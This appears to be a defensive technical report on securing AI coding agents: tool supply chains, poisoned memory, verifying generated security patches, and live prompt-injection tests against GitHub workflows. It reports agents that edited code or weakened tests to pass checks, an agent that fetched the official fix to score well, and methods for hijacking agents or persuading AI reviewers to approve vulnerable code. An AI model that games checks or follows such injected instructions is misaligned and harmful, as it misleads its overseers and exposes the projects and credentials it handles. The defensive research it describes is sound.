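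*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), an individual proposal with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, describes how to set up large numbers of agents without an administrator registering each one by hand. The platform that runs an agent signs a statement identifying it. An outside service that has agreed once to trust the platform can then give the agent a token, even if it has never encountered that agent before. The proposal covers only agents acting in their own name and leaves acting for a user to other standards. It has no formal standing at the IETF.

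Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, but suspects the answer is a blend of the two. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the OAuth group is re-examining old assumptions because software now acts with less direct human involvement. After an IETF meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan also asked what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for (*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, 2026). Logs that trace every agent action to a maintainer also record that maintainer's work in detail.

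### Tools that carry instructions

Many agents get extra abilities from third-party skills, plugins or MCP servers. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the harness loads for a certain kind of task. A plugin adds functions to the harness. Czarniak advises teams to treat skills and MCP servers as untrusted parts of the software supply chain, like any outside library.

Third-party tools are riskier than most libraries because they can harm an agent through text as well as code. Pinning fixes a tool at an exact version, so the agent runs the same code that somebody reviewed. A signature shows who published the tool and that nobody has altered it since. Anthropic argues that these measures address malicious code but not prompt injection. For example, pinning and signing the GitHub connector mentioned earlier wouldn't stop it from loading a poisoned README file. A skill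 can contain harmful instructions in the package itself, and a signature would only confirm that they came from the publisher.

A team can read and pin the code of a tool it installs locally, but the operator of a remote MCP server can change it at any time after the team has approved it. The server also supplies the tool descriptions that the model reads, so a change to them can add new text to the agent's context. Even an honest update can create risk. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write, and recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner in the company has reviewed them. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises people to try any others with fake data first.

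OpenAI points out that a tool that reads sensitive data and another that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they create a way to leak the data. It wants companies to test such combinations as well as individual tools. It also wants them to keep a list of approved tools, with an owner for each tool and a quick way to turn it off.

Some tools may ask users for secrets directly. The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation, which lets tools request more information from the user partway through a task. NIST warns that it could be used to request passwords, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol's documentation includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but that is only an instruction. The risk is mainly to developers who work with agents interactively.

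### The TrapDoor packages

In May 2026, attackers published packages that steal credentials once installed on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the public registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust. The Hacker News (2026), quoting the security company Socket, reported more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions. The earliest activity came on the evening of 22 May, and a cluster of accounts then published new packages in quick succession.

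Socket reported that the campaign, called TrapDoor, targeted developers in the cryptocurrency and AI communities. The malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets, browser data, cloud credentials, environment variables and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers. Several npm packages shared a component that searched for credentials and checked whether AWS and GitHub tokens were valid.

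Developer machines and pipeline runners often hold these things. An agent could expose the job's credentials just by installing a malicious package, because the code doesn't have to fool a model. Pinning wouldn't help if the first version the team installed was malicious. An agent that picks its own libraries adds to the risk, because it may install a package that no developer has looked at. Czarniak recommends fetching outside libraries only through a central store that screens them. The store also needs careful isolation, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a package service.

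Limiting credentials would reduce what such malware could gain. A short-lived token may still work when the malware checks it, since it can do so immediately. If a proxy outside the sandbox held the real credentials, the malware would find none to steal, but it could still try to send requests through the proxy while the job ran.

### Memory between runs

An injection can outlast its original run if the agent saves what it has learned. OpenAI warns that poisoned memory can spread harmful influence to later tasks and other users. Revoking the agent's token won't remove the poisoned memory, and neither will reloading a clean snapshot if the memory is stored outside it.

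Since September, GitHub's autofix agent has consulted Copilot Memory before working on a security alert and saved the pattern of its fix afterwards (Smith, 2026, *GitHub's Security Autofix Agent Now Remembers What It Fixed*). GitHub's code review and cloud agents can use the same memories. Both autofix and the memory are public previews, and an organisation's administrator has to switch the memory on.

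GitHub has built some protection into the way Copilot stores facts about a repository. Each fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation against the current branch before using the fact. Facts stay within the repository where Copilot learned them, and GitHub deletes any that go unused for 28 days.

These checks should catch outdated memories, but they may not catch deliberate deception. If an attacker gets misleading code into the repository, a false memory could cite that code and pass. The 28-day limit wouldn't remove a false memory that agents keep using. Sharing memories also makes the agents more likely to make the same mistakes. If autofix saved a faulty pattern as the project's standard fix, the code reviewer could learn to accept it. These risks follow from the design, and Smith doesn't report any attacks that exploited them.

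Anthropic expects that harnesses will increasingly need to scan saved material for injections when a session starts. OpenAI recommends isolating and reviewing persistent memory, and ensuring that it can't redirect sensitive actions. A team could also record which run wrote each memory. GitHub does something similar, by trust level, for the caches in its Agentic Workflows. After an attack, the team could delete everything the hijacked run had saved and check any memories that later runs had built on it.

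## From generated patch to merged fix

A faulty fix can do harm even when nobody has hijacked the agent that wrote it, because the team may close the ticket and stop investigating a flaw that is still there. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) calls a patch that blocks the proof-of-concept exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance.

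### One SQL injection fix, step by step

Suppose a web shop lets customers search their own orders by recipient's name or order number. The program pastes whatever the customer types into a database query. An apostrophe in the name box can end the search term early, so the database reads the rest of the text as part of the query. A security agent has found this flaw, called SQL injection, and written a proof of concept (PoC) that uses the name box to list other customers' orders.

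The agent could stop the PoC by making the page reject any name that contains an apostrophe. But that would leave the root cause, which is that the program builds its query by joining pieces of text. An attacker could still use the order number box, where the attack needs no apostrophe. The patch would also stop anyone from searching for a parcel sent to Ms O'Brien. A parameterised query would fix the root cause by sending the instructions and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as instructions.

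Anthropic recommends starting with a test that fails on the old code, then checking the patch in four steps, cheapest first: build it, rerun the PoC, run the existing tests, and have a fresh agent attack it. Czarniak adds a pull request, a human review and a way to reverse the change after release. The apostrophe filter would get quite far:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Result for the apostrophe filter |
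|---|---|---|---|
| Run the new test on the old code | A test that passes whether or not the flaw exists | Routes that the test doesn't use | The test fails, as it should |
| Build the patch and rerun the new test | Code that doesn't compile, or a fix that does nothing | Everything outside the test | Passes |
| Rerun the original PoC | A fix that doesn't stop the known attack | Variants of the attack | Passes |
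| Run the existing tests | Damage to features that have tests | Damage to features that don't | Passes, unless a test uses a name like O'Brien |
| Have a fresh agent attack the patch | Incomplete fixes | Attacks that the agent doesn't think of | Fails if the agent tries the order number |
| Human review of the pull request | A wrong approach, or a broken business rule | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Fails if the reviewer sees that the query still joins text |
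| Release, with rollback ready | Faults that users or monitoring notice | Flaws that nobody notices | Customers may complain, but not about the order number |

After the merge, the new test can also catch changes that bring the flaw back. Anthropic warns that without the test, it becomes hard to prove afterwards that the bug was real.

Rerunning the PoC helps the agent as well as the reviewer. One penetration tester told Anthropic that generated patches were inconsistent until the harness prompted the model to check them against the PoC, and then their quality jumped. Another team's most common problem was patches so restrictive that they cut a service off from others it depended on. Existing tests would catch that only if they covered those connections.

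Anthropic also has the model search for other instances of the same mistake, since a codebase with one SQL injection flaw tends to have more. But it recommends the smallest change that fixes the root cause, without tidying nearby code. A team can do both by putting each unrelated fix in its own pull request.

The agent shouldn't be able to change the tests that judge its patch. Cloudflare's agents edited source code to make their exploits work, and an agent could likewise weaken a test to make its fix pass. The harness can avoid this by running its own copies of the PoC and the existing tests. The agent's new tests should go in separate files. Le and colleagues saw a correct fix fail because the agent had added its test to a file that the maintainers' tests also needed to change.

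### Fixes in the editor and on the runner

Czarniak describes two ways to deliver fixes, one of which is in the editor. A scanner runs in the background and marks suspicious lines. The developer can dismiss a false alarm on a particular line so it doesn't reappear, or ask an agent for a repair. The developer reads the patch before committing it. Czarniak would limit these agents to small, local fixes, such as replacing an unsafe query with a parameterised one, because agents that rewrite many files often break the program's logic.

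An agent on a pipeline runner reviews committed code without anyone watching. This setup suits repairs that no single developer would make while working on something else. For instance, if the web shop built its queries in 30 places, the agent could propose one shared function to replace them all.

These larger changes can do more damage, so Czarniak restricts runner agents to opening pull requests. An agent that rewrote a complicated authorisation check directly in the main branch could lock customers out or let strangers in before anyone had read the code. A pull request gives the pipeline time to run the regression tests and the original PoC, and an engineer time to check the logic.

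The agent's permissions have to enforce this rule, since an instruction in its prompt might not. Its token shouldn't let it write to the main branch, approve a pull request or merge one. The team also has to check its other automation, because if a bot merges every pull request that passes the tests, the agent can change the main branch even if its own token doesn't allow that.

Keeping fixes local makes them easier to review, but it may also encourage shallow ones. An agent that can edit only one function can't fix a mistake in another, though it can often add a check that hides the mistake's effects.

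### Automatic checks from GitHub and Microsoft

In June 2026, GitHub extended its automatic checks to code from other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* describes three of the checks: CodeQL, the company's static scanner, looks for vulnerable patterns; GitHub compares any new libraries with its database of security advisories; and a secret scanner looks for keys and tokens. If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request. The checks are on by default and don't require a security licence.

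GitHub reports that the same checks on its own agent's code have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025, but it doesn't say how many problems the checks missed. The checks are designed to find new flaws, so they don't establish that a patch has fixed the old one. They may also miss a malicious library like those in the TrapDoor campaign if attackers published it an hour ago and the advisory database doesn't list it yet.

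When someone assigns a code scanning alert to GitHub's Copilot, the agent explores the code, writes a fix, reruns CodeQL and opens a draft pull request, usually within two to four minutes, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). In the pull request, Copilot explains the fix and lists the checks it ran.

Rerunning the scan can't confirm every fix. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, Copilot uses CodeQL's standard set of queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a team's custom queries or the extended security set. GitHub doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' tools either. When an alert disappears, it means only that the scanner no longer recognises the pattern. Running the proof-of-concept exploit would show whether the attack still works.

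Another weakness of working from alerts, Czarniak points out, is that a model given one specific warning may focus on the flagged line and miss a larger design flaw in the same file.

Microsoft now offers a similar tool in Azure DevOps, its service for hosting code and running pipelines. Laura Jiang announced in "Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies" (*Azure DevOps Blog*, 21 October 2026) that autofix can now also repair vulnerable libraries and respond to alerts from other companies' scanners. Autofix prepares the change in the background, and the team decides what to merge. Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning* describes the result as a pull request that people can review, edit and merge as usual.

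### How often generated patches are correct

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) measures how many bad patches get past the usual automatic checks. The team, based at Georgia Tech, tested ten agent-model combinations on 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and fix flaws. Each combination had three attempts per crash. The harness compiled each patch, ran the project's tests and replayed the input that had caused the crash. Researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

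Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, depending on the combination. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes, and the weakest fixed about 36. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 33 of the same 63, so agents have improved. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The reviewers found 145 wrong patches, each of which could have more than one fault. The most common fault, in 55 of them, was changing the program's intended behavior. In 38, the patch treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory when the mistake was in calculating its size, and 28 added a check in the right place but made it too weak.

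Hand review of this kind is slow, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built stricter automatic tests for 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They generated variants of each PoC to find incomplete fixes. They also ran harmless inputs through the agent's version and a correctly repaired version, and compared the outputs. A patch had to pass all of these tests, as well as the project's own, to count as a solution:

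| Agent and model | Stopped the original PoC | Also stopped its variants | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Testing patches against the PoC alone did not reliably show even which agent was better. GPT-5 stopped far more of the PoCs than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. In one case, an agent prevented a crash by deleting the whole feature that contained it. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later test, 41 added an incomplete check near where the program crashed.

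Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay away from where the program crashed, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary mix of flaws. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed the strict tests still left the root cause partly unfixed.

A team repairing a new flaw has no correct version to compare its patch with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs. In the web shop, this would reveal that searches for O'Brien had stopped working. This comparison doesn't distinguish accidental changes from those a good fix requires, so somebody has to look at the differences.

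Le and colleagues used the maintainers' judgement as the standard. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests each project's developers added with their fix. One bug was in a PHP function that builds a list of values between two endpoints. A cautious patch makes the function reject certain mixtures of numbers and text, which stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept some of those mixtures, and only the developers' new test checks for this.

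*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61% of the bugs. Some of the patches that failed the tests may have been secure but made a different, reasonable choice about how the program should behave.

Agents can also score well by finding or remembering the answer. Pogorelec describes an agent with web access that fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches on an older benchmark of public flaws closely resembled the developers' original ones. A newly discovered flaw has no published fix to copy, so such tests may overstate how well agents can fix one.

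The most alarming figures come from a disputed study by the password manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six complex flaws disclosed between March and May 2026. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 53.9% of the 6,080 patches failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or both. Only 26.0% fixed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour.

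*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarises objections to the study from another security company, Trail of Bits. The company said that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models used only default reasoning settings. It calculated that 86% of the 3,067 patches it counted had blocked the supplied exploit. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the study contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research.

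Trail of Bits has an interest in the dispute, because it was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the study criticised. Blocking the supplied exploit is also the weak standard that proved misleading in the other studies. Still, the study included deliberately bad instructions, so it can't measure how often a well-run pipeline fails. The 26% is better read as a result for hard flaws under mixed conditions.

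Newer models have done well on a job that also includes finding the flaw. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, planted vulnerabilities in real projects to create 250 tasks. The agents received the code and a threat model, but no description of the flaws and no internet access. To pass, a patch had to block the planted flaws' exploits and keep the program working:

| Agent | Passed on an average attempt | Passed at least once in four | Average cost per attempt |
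|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

Authentication flaws were among the hardest for agents. The best agent passed 59.8% of the time on those, compared with 79.5% on flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets. These scores aren't comparable with PatchBench's because the tasks and tests differ.

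The higher figures for four attempts depend on being able to pick out the successful one. The benchmark does this with hidden tests, which a security team doesn't have. Team Atlanta tried having a model compare several agents' patches and choose the best, with no test results beyond the automatic checks that all of them had passed. The chosen patches were at least as good as those from the best single agent. Three candidates were usually enough, and more didn't reliably help.

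### What a human reviewer can add

Anthropic says a person still needs to own each patch, even after all the automatic checks. A reviewer may know something that probably isn't in the code, for example that another team is about to replace the service, or that a strange-looking exception exists for one large customer.

But people don't always look closely. As described earlier, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. A code reviewer may likewise see a long series of agent requests, most of them harmless and all easy to approve.

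The 93% is the approval rate for agents' prompts, not for code review, and most of those prompts may have deserved approval. Reviewers also usually have more time than someone whose agent is waiting, and their names stay on the change. Still, suppose 100 patches pass the build, the PoC and the existing tests, and 20 of them are wrong, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's test. If reviewers approved 93 of the 100, at least 13 wrong patches would get through, even if all seven rejected patches were wrong.

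Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, generated patches would save much less work on the hardest flaws, though probably not on simple ones. Maintainers already have far more reported flaws than fixes, so time spent reviewing a bad patch delays other repairs.

A team can make reviews easier by keeping patches small and attaching the new test, the PoC's result and any differences in output. The agent's own explanation is less reliable evidence, because a persuasive argument can sway both a busy person and a verifier model. A second AI reviewer can help, but attackers can manipulate it too.

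### Merging some fixes without a person

Supporters of automatic merging argue that people can't check fixes fast enough. Apiiro argues on its *AutoFix* product page that having a person check every fix is neither effective nor efficient "at this volume and speed". It reports that its tool fixed 118 risks at a healthcare company in 7.2 hours of computing time and saved developers nearly nine weeks of work. Apiiro sells the tool, and these figures don't show how many of the fixes were correct.

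If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, merging a patch that is probably right may be better than leaving the flaw open until someone can review the patch on Monday. Some changes are also easy to check, such as updating a library to a version that fixes a known flaw and passes the project's tests. Human review may add very little when one person approves 50 of these updates a day.

The main argument against automatic merging is that some patches pass every test and are still wrong. Such patches may leave a flaw open while everyone believes it is fixed. Automatic merging also removes the last barrier against a hijacked agent, which could hide a vulnerability in a proposed fix. If hundreds of patches came from one model, they could all share the same weakness. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated pipelines are currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix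 known flaws, but their disputed test can't support such a broad claim.

GitHub, Microsoft and Anthropic all leave the decision to merge to a person in the products described here. A team that wants to merge some patches without human approval could begin with library updates and other routine, easily reversed changes, and exclude authentication, payments and the pipeline's own files. Ordinary code can enforce those limits by checking which files a patch touches. The team could also merge an urgent fix immediately but keep the ticket open until someone has reviewed it. Customers would get whatever protection the patch provides, and the open ticket would avoid much of the false assurance that Le and colleagues warn about.

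### Rollback, pinned models and audit records

Czarniak advises teams to set up automatic rollback, because even a reviewed patch can break something in production. If the pipeline detects a sudden rise in errors after a release, it can restore the previous version.

Rolling back a security fix restores the vulnerability, and by then outsiders may have read the patch and worked out what was wrong. The team therefore needs a temporary defence, such as switching off the order search until a better fix is ready. Rollback also can't recover data that an attacker has already taken.

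The agent can change between fixes because model providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. A harness that worked last week may then behave differently. Czarniak recommends pinning the model, which means requesting a specific frozen version. Pinning also makes a bad patch easier to investigate because the team can run the same model again, although its answers will still vary.

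A pinned model doesn't improve, and the provider eventually withdraws it. Team Atlanta found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced correct patches clearly more often than Opus 4.5, so staying on an old version can mean accepting worse fixes. But switching to a better model may not be enough. Shen and colleagues attribute part of one competition system's weak results to components designed around older models, including one that restricted every patch to a single function. Before switching, a team could have the new model repair a set of past flaws and compare its fixes with the old model's.

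Czarniak also wants a permanent record of every automated fix, including the exact model version that proposed it, the test results that supported it and the engineer who approved the merge. Auditors may ask for such records under standards like SOC 2, which covers companies that handle customers' data, and PCI DSS, which covers payment cards.

For the web shop, a record might show which model version wrote the parameterised query, that the PoC failed against it, that all the existing tests passed, and which engineer approved it. If the team later learns that this model often writes incomplete database fixes, it can use the records to find all the others the model wrote. The engineer's name shows who was responsible, but not how carefully they read the code.

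### Keeping code and unpatched findings private

To write a patch, the agent sends source code to the model provider, often with a description of the flaw and a working PoC. The zero data retention agreement that Czarniak recommends bars the provider from keeping this material after processing it.

Unpatched findings are especially sensitive because a finding with a PoC is nearly a finished attack, whereas someone who steals source code still has to find a flaw. If the provider keeps no data, an attacker who later breaks into its systems can't steal the findings there. The danger falls once customers have installed the fix, so a team that can't avoid retention, as in Anthropic's verification programme, should at least ask how long the data is kept and who can read it.

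The agreement covers only the provider, so copies of the material may remain in the agent's transcripts, the pipeline's logs and the team's audit records, which Czarniak wants to be permanent. The team can keep the model version, test results and approver's name in the permanent record and store the PoC separately, under tighter access controls. An open-source project also has to be careful about where the agent works, because a draft pull request in a public repository reveals the flaw before users can install the fix.

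## Attack tests on working pipelines

A team can find out how well its guardrails work together by attacking its own pipeline. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a framework that runs prompt injection attacks in live GitHub workflows. They tested five workflows that run coding agents from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In each workflow, an outsider's contribution could start the agent without anyone's approval.

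### How a live test works

Each test takes place in a temporary repository, so no real project is at risk:

1. GitInject creates the repository and adds the workflow, some source code and the credentials the job needs.
2. It opens a pull request, an issue or a comment that contains the attack.
3. GitHub starts the job on a real runner, where the agent reads the contribution and does its work.
4. GitInject checks the result and deletes the repository.

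When an attack tries to steal a credential, ordinary code checks whether the credential has appeared somewhere it shouldn't, such as a comment. The attacker's text can't mislead this check, though it might mislead a model. An attack that makes a reviewer overlook a flaw leaves no such trace, so a model judges the review, and the researchers checked each of its verdicts by hand.

The study covers eleven attacks, several of which apply to more than one workflow. In total there were 23 combinations, and 15 of them worked on at least one model:

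| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

The billing attack uses a very long pull request to make the model write a very long answer. Each pull request cost the owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred would therefore cost at most $111, far less than the damage an attacker could do with stolen credentials.

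Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. With so few runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that worked every time could have a rate as low as 57% (the limits of 95% confidence intervals). A failure also doesn't show whether attacks the researchers didn't try would work.

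### What simulated tests missed

Most prompt injection benchmarks only simulate an agent's tools. Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten pipeline attacks for three such benchmarks and compared the results with live runs in 69 matched cases. The attack worked live in 14 cases. AgentDojo labelled 10 of these (71.4%) as safe, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14.

The main reason is that a simulated shell doesn't contain everything a real runner does. When a hijacked agent looks for the credential that GitHub saves on a real runner, the simulated shell returns nothing, so the attack appears to fail.

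Simulators can also show an attack succeeding when it would fail on the real platform. A model suggested using a misleading error message to get an agent that repairs failing tests to release unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five live runs from the repository owner's account, but when the researchers repeated it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the job. A simulator wouldn't have included the rule that blocked the job, and a team that tests only from its own accounts could also wrongly conclude that the attack works for outsiders.

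Six of the ten attacks depended on things that exist only on a live runner, so the comparison was bound to show a gap, and the 71.4% isn't a general error rate for AgentDojo. A simulator with decoy credentials in the right places would do better, but its developers would need to know in advance where an agent might look.

### Results by model and route

Isbarov and colleagues also sent the same malicious instructions by two routes. One was the text of a pull request or issue, and the other was an instruction file, which the harness loads as the project's own guidance. The table counts the attacks that worked, leaving out the billing attack:

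| Model | Pull request or issue text | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in pull request or issue text, but seven of the nine followed the malicious instruction files. The wording seems to have mattered little. The researchers had a model rephrase two of the attacks ten times each and tried the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in an instruction file and none worked in a pull request.

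Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both. The study doesn't establish why, and two attacks per model are too few to show a trend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which need their own tests.

A model that resists attacks by one route may be weak on another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models in AgentDojo by placing the same text in either a tool's output or its description. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%), the safer model by one route was not the safer one by the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash worked 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through tool descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. GPT-5.4, which had resisted GitInject's instruction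 files, was 29.4 percentage points more vulnerable through tool descriptions than through tool output. Most models differed less, but a team can't know how much its own model differs without testing both routes.

The platform can also affect whether an attack works. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two attacks on Claude Code in workflows they wrote for GitLab and Hugging Face. Attacks through instruction files worked every time on both platforms. Attacks through pull request text failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they stole a token in all five runs and manipulated a review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent trusts instruction files and pull request text equally.

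### Exposed workflows on GitHub

These tests show what can go wrong in five workflows, but not how many projects are exposed. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. The researchers' software traced whether an outsider's text could reach an agent, or reach a later script through the agent's answer. It flagged 519 cases, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows. They reported 187 previously unknown cases and received 26 replies. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases when the study came out.

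Attackers can influence a pipeline through the agent's answer, a route that is easy to overlook. In OpenAI's own Codex repository, an agent chose labels for each new issue and a later job applied them. An attacker who misled the agent could influence that job even if the agent had no tools. The job only applied labels, but a script that used an agent's answer to choose what to publish would be much more dangerous.

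*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured hidden text on GitHub addressed to AI agents and found that it was mainly used by projects to direct their own agents. A filter that treated all such text as an attack would therefore probably raise many false alarms.

### What each defence stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request: four credential thefts, four manipulated reviews and the billing attack. They also counted how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still complete, such as finding a vulnerability or checking a fix:

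| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Useful tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not storing the checkout credential | 6 | 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing Markdown files | 3 | 4 |
| Three-part baseline (all of the above) | 2 | 4 |
| Author filter alone | 0 | 4 |
| Baseline plus author filter | 0 | 3 |
| Removing the agent's power to merge | 9 | 4 |

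The first defence is the easiest to recommend. GitHub's standard step for fetching a repository's code (the checkout) saves a repository token on the runner, where the agent may find it. Changing one setting prevents this, and doing so stopped three of the four thefts without preventing any useful tasks. The fourth theft targeted a Gemini API key, which the setting doesn't affect. In that test, the researchers had also chosen a trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets, an option that Google documents with a warning.

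The three-part baseline also restricts the agent's tools and removes Markdown files, including instruction files, from the copy the agent reads. Only the billing attack and one manipulated review still worked, but the agent could no longer complete one task, which needed a shell. Losing the shell may be acceptable for an agent that only reviews pull requests, but one that also runs exploits would need isolation instead.

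Removing Markdown files also removes legitimate documentation, and it may miss other files whose instructions an agent follows. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, and Claude's GitHub action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test either as an attack route, but they warn that the list of trusted files grows as vendors add features.

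Protecting credentials doesn't stop attacks that manipulate reviews, because those attacks don't use credentials. In one test, a pull request added a flawed security check and an instruction file that declared that kind of code outside the review's scope. Claude reviewed the rest and didn't report the flaw, although it found it when the file was absent. A policy check would have had nothing to block. Removing the agent's power to merge didn't correct the review either, so a person deciding whether to merge would be reading a misleading review.

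The author filter stopped all nine attacks by refusing to run the agent on pull requests from anyone outside a trusted list. All nine came from outsiders, so the perfect score reflects the choice of attacks. The filter wouldn't stop a malicious instruction file that somebody had already merged, or an attacker who had taken over a trusted contributor's account. The other defences could still limit the damage in those cases, so they are worth combining with the filter even though the filter alone scored better. The filter has a serious drawback for open-source projects, because they lose automatic review of strangers' code, which may need review the most.

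Isbarov and colleagues left human approval out of the comparison because it changes the service from automatic review to review on request.

### Persuading an AI reviewer

An attacker can manipulate a review without an instruction file. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, wrote pull requests that reintroduced 33 vulnerabilities that 20 real projects had fixed. They submitted these to Claude Code and to CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, in private copies of the projects. When the descriptions were neutral, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

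Stock claims that an expert had written the code, or that it was correct, didn't help the attacker and sometimes made the reviewer suspicious. The attacker did much better when a model rewrote the description after each rejection to answer the reviewer's objections. The reviewer eventually approved 32 of the 33 pull requests, at an average cost of less than $2 per attempt. An attacker can practise like this on a private copy, so the project receives only the final version.

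When the researchers repeated the reviews that had ended in approval, Claude Code approved the change again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. After the researchers removed the descriptions, commit messages and code comments, the reviewers caught every flaw they had caught with neutral text. A team could therefore run a first review on the code alone, although honest descriptions often contain information that a reviewer needs.

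Newer models resist persuasion better. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on the same vulnerable changes with 15 kinds of misleading description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust. Weaker models often accepted claims they couldn't check, such as a statement that the team had already approved the change. GLM-5 rejected over 80% of the changes it approved on that pretext when they came with other descriptions. Reviewers did better with claims they could check against the code, such as a false mention of new tests.

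But an attacker can also change the code. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, had an agent repair whatever the reviewer complained about while keeping the vulnerability exploitable in another way. In one case the agent blocked the reported route to files outside a web server's folder but left a second route open. The researchers tried this with 159 known vulnerabilities and up to five rounds of review, and counted a success only if the approved code was still exploitable:

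| What the attacker could change | Sonnet 5 reviewer | GPT-5.5 reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions or comments only (best method) | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Code only | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Code, description and replies to the reviewer | 44.0% | Not tested |

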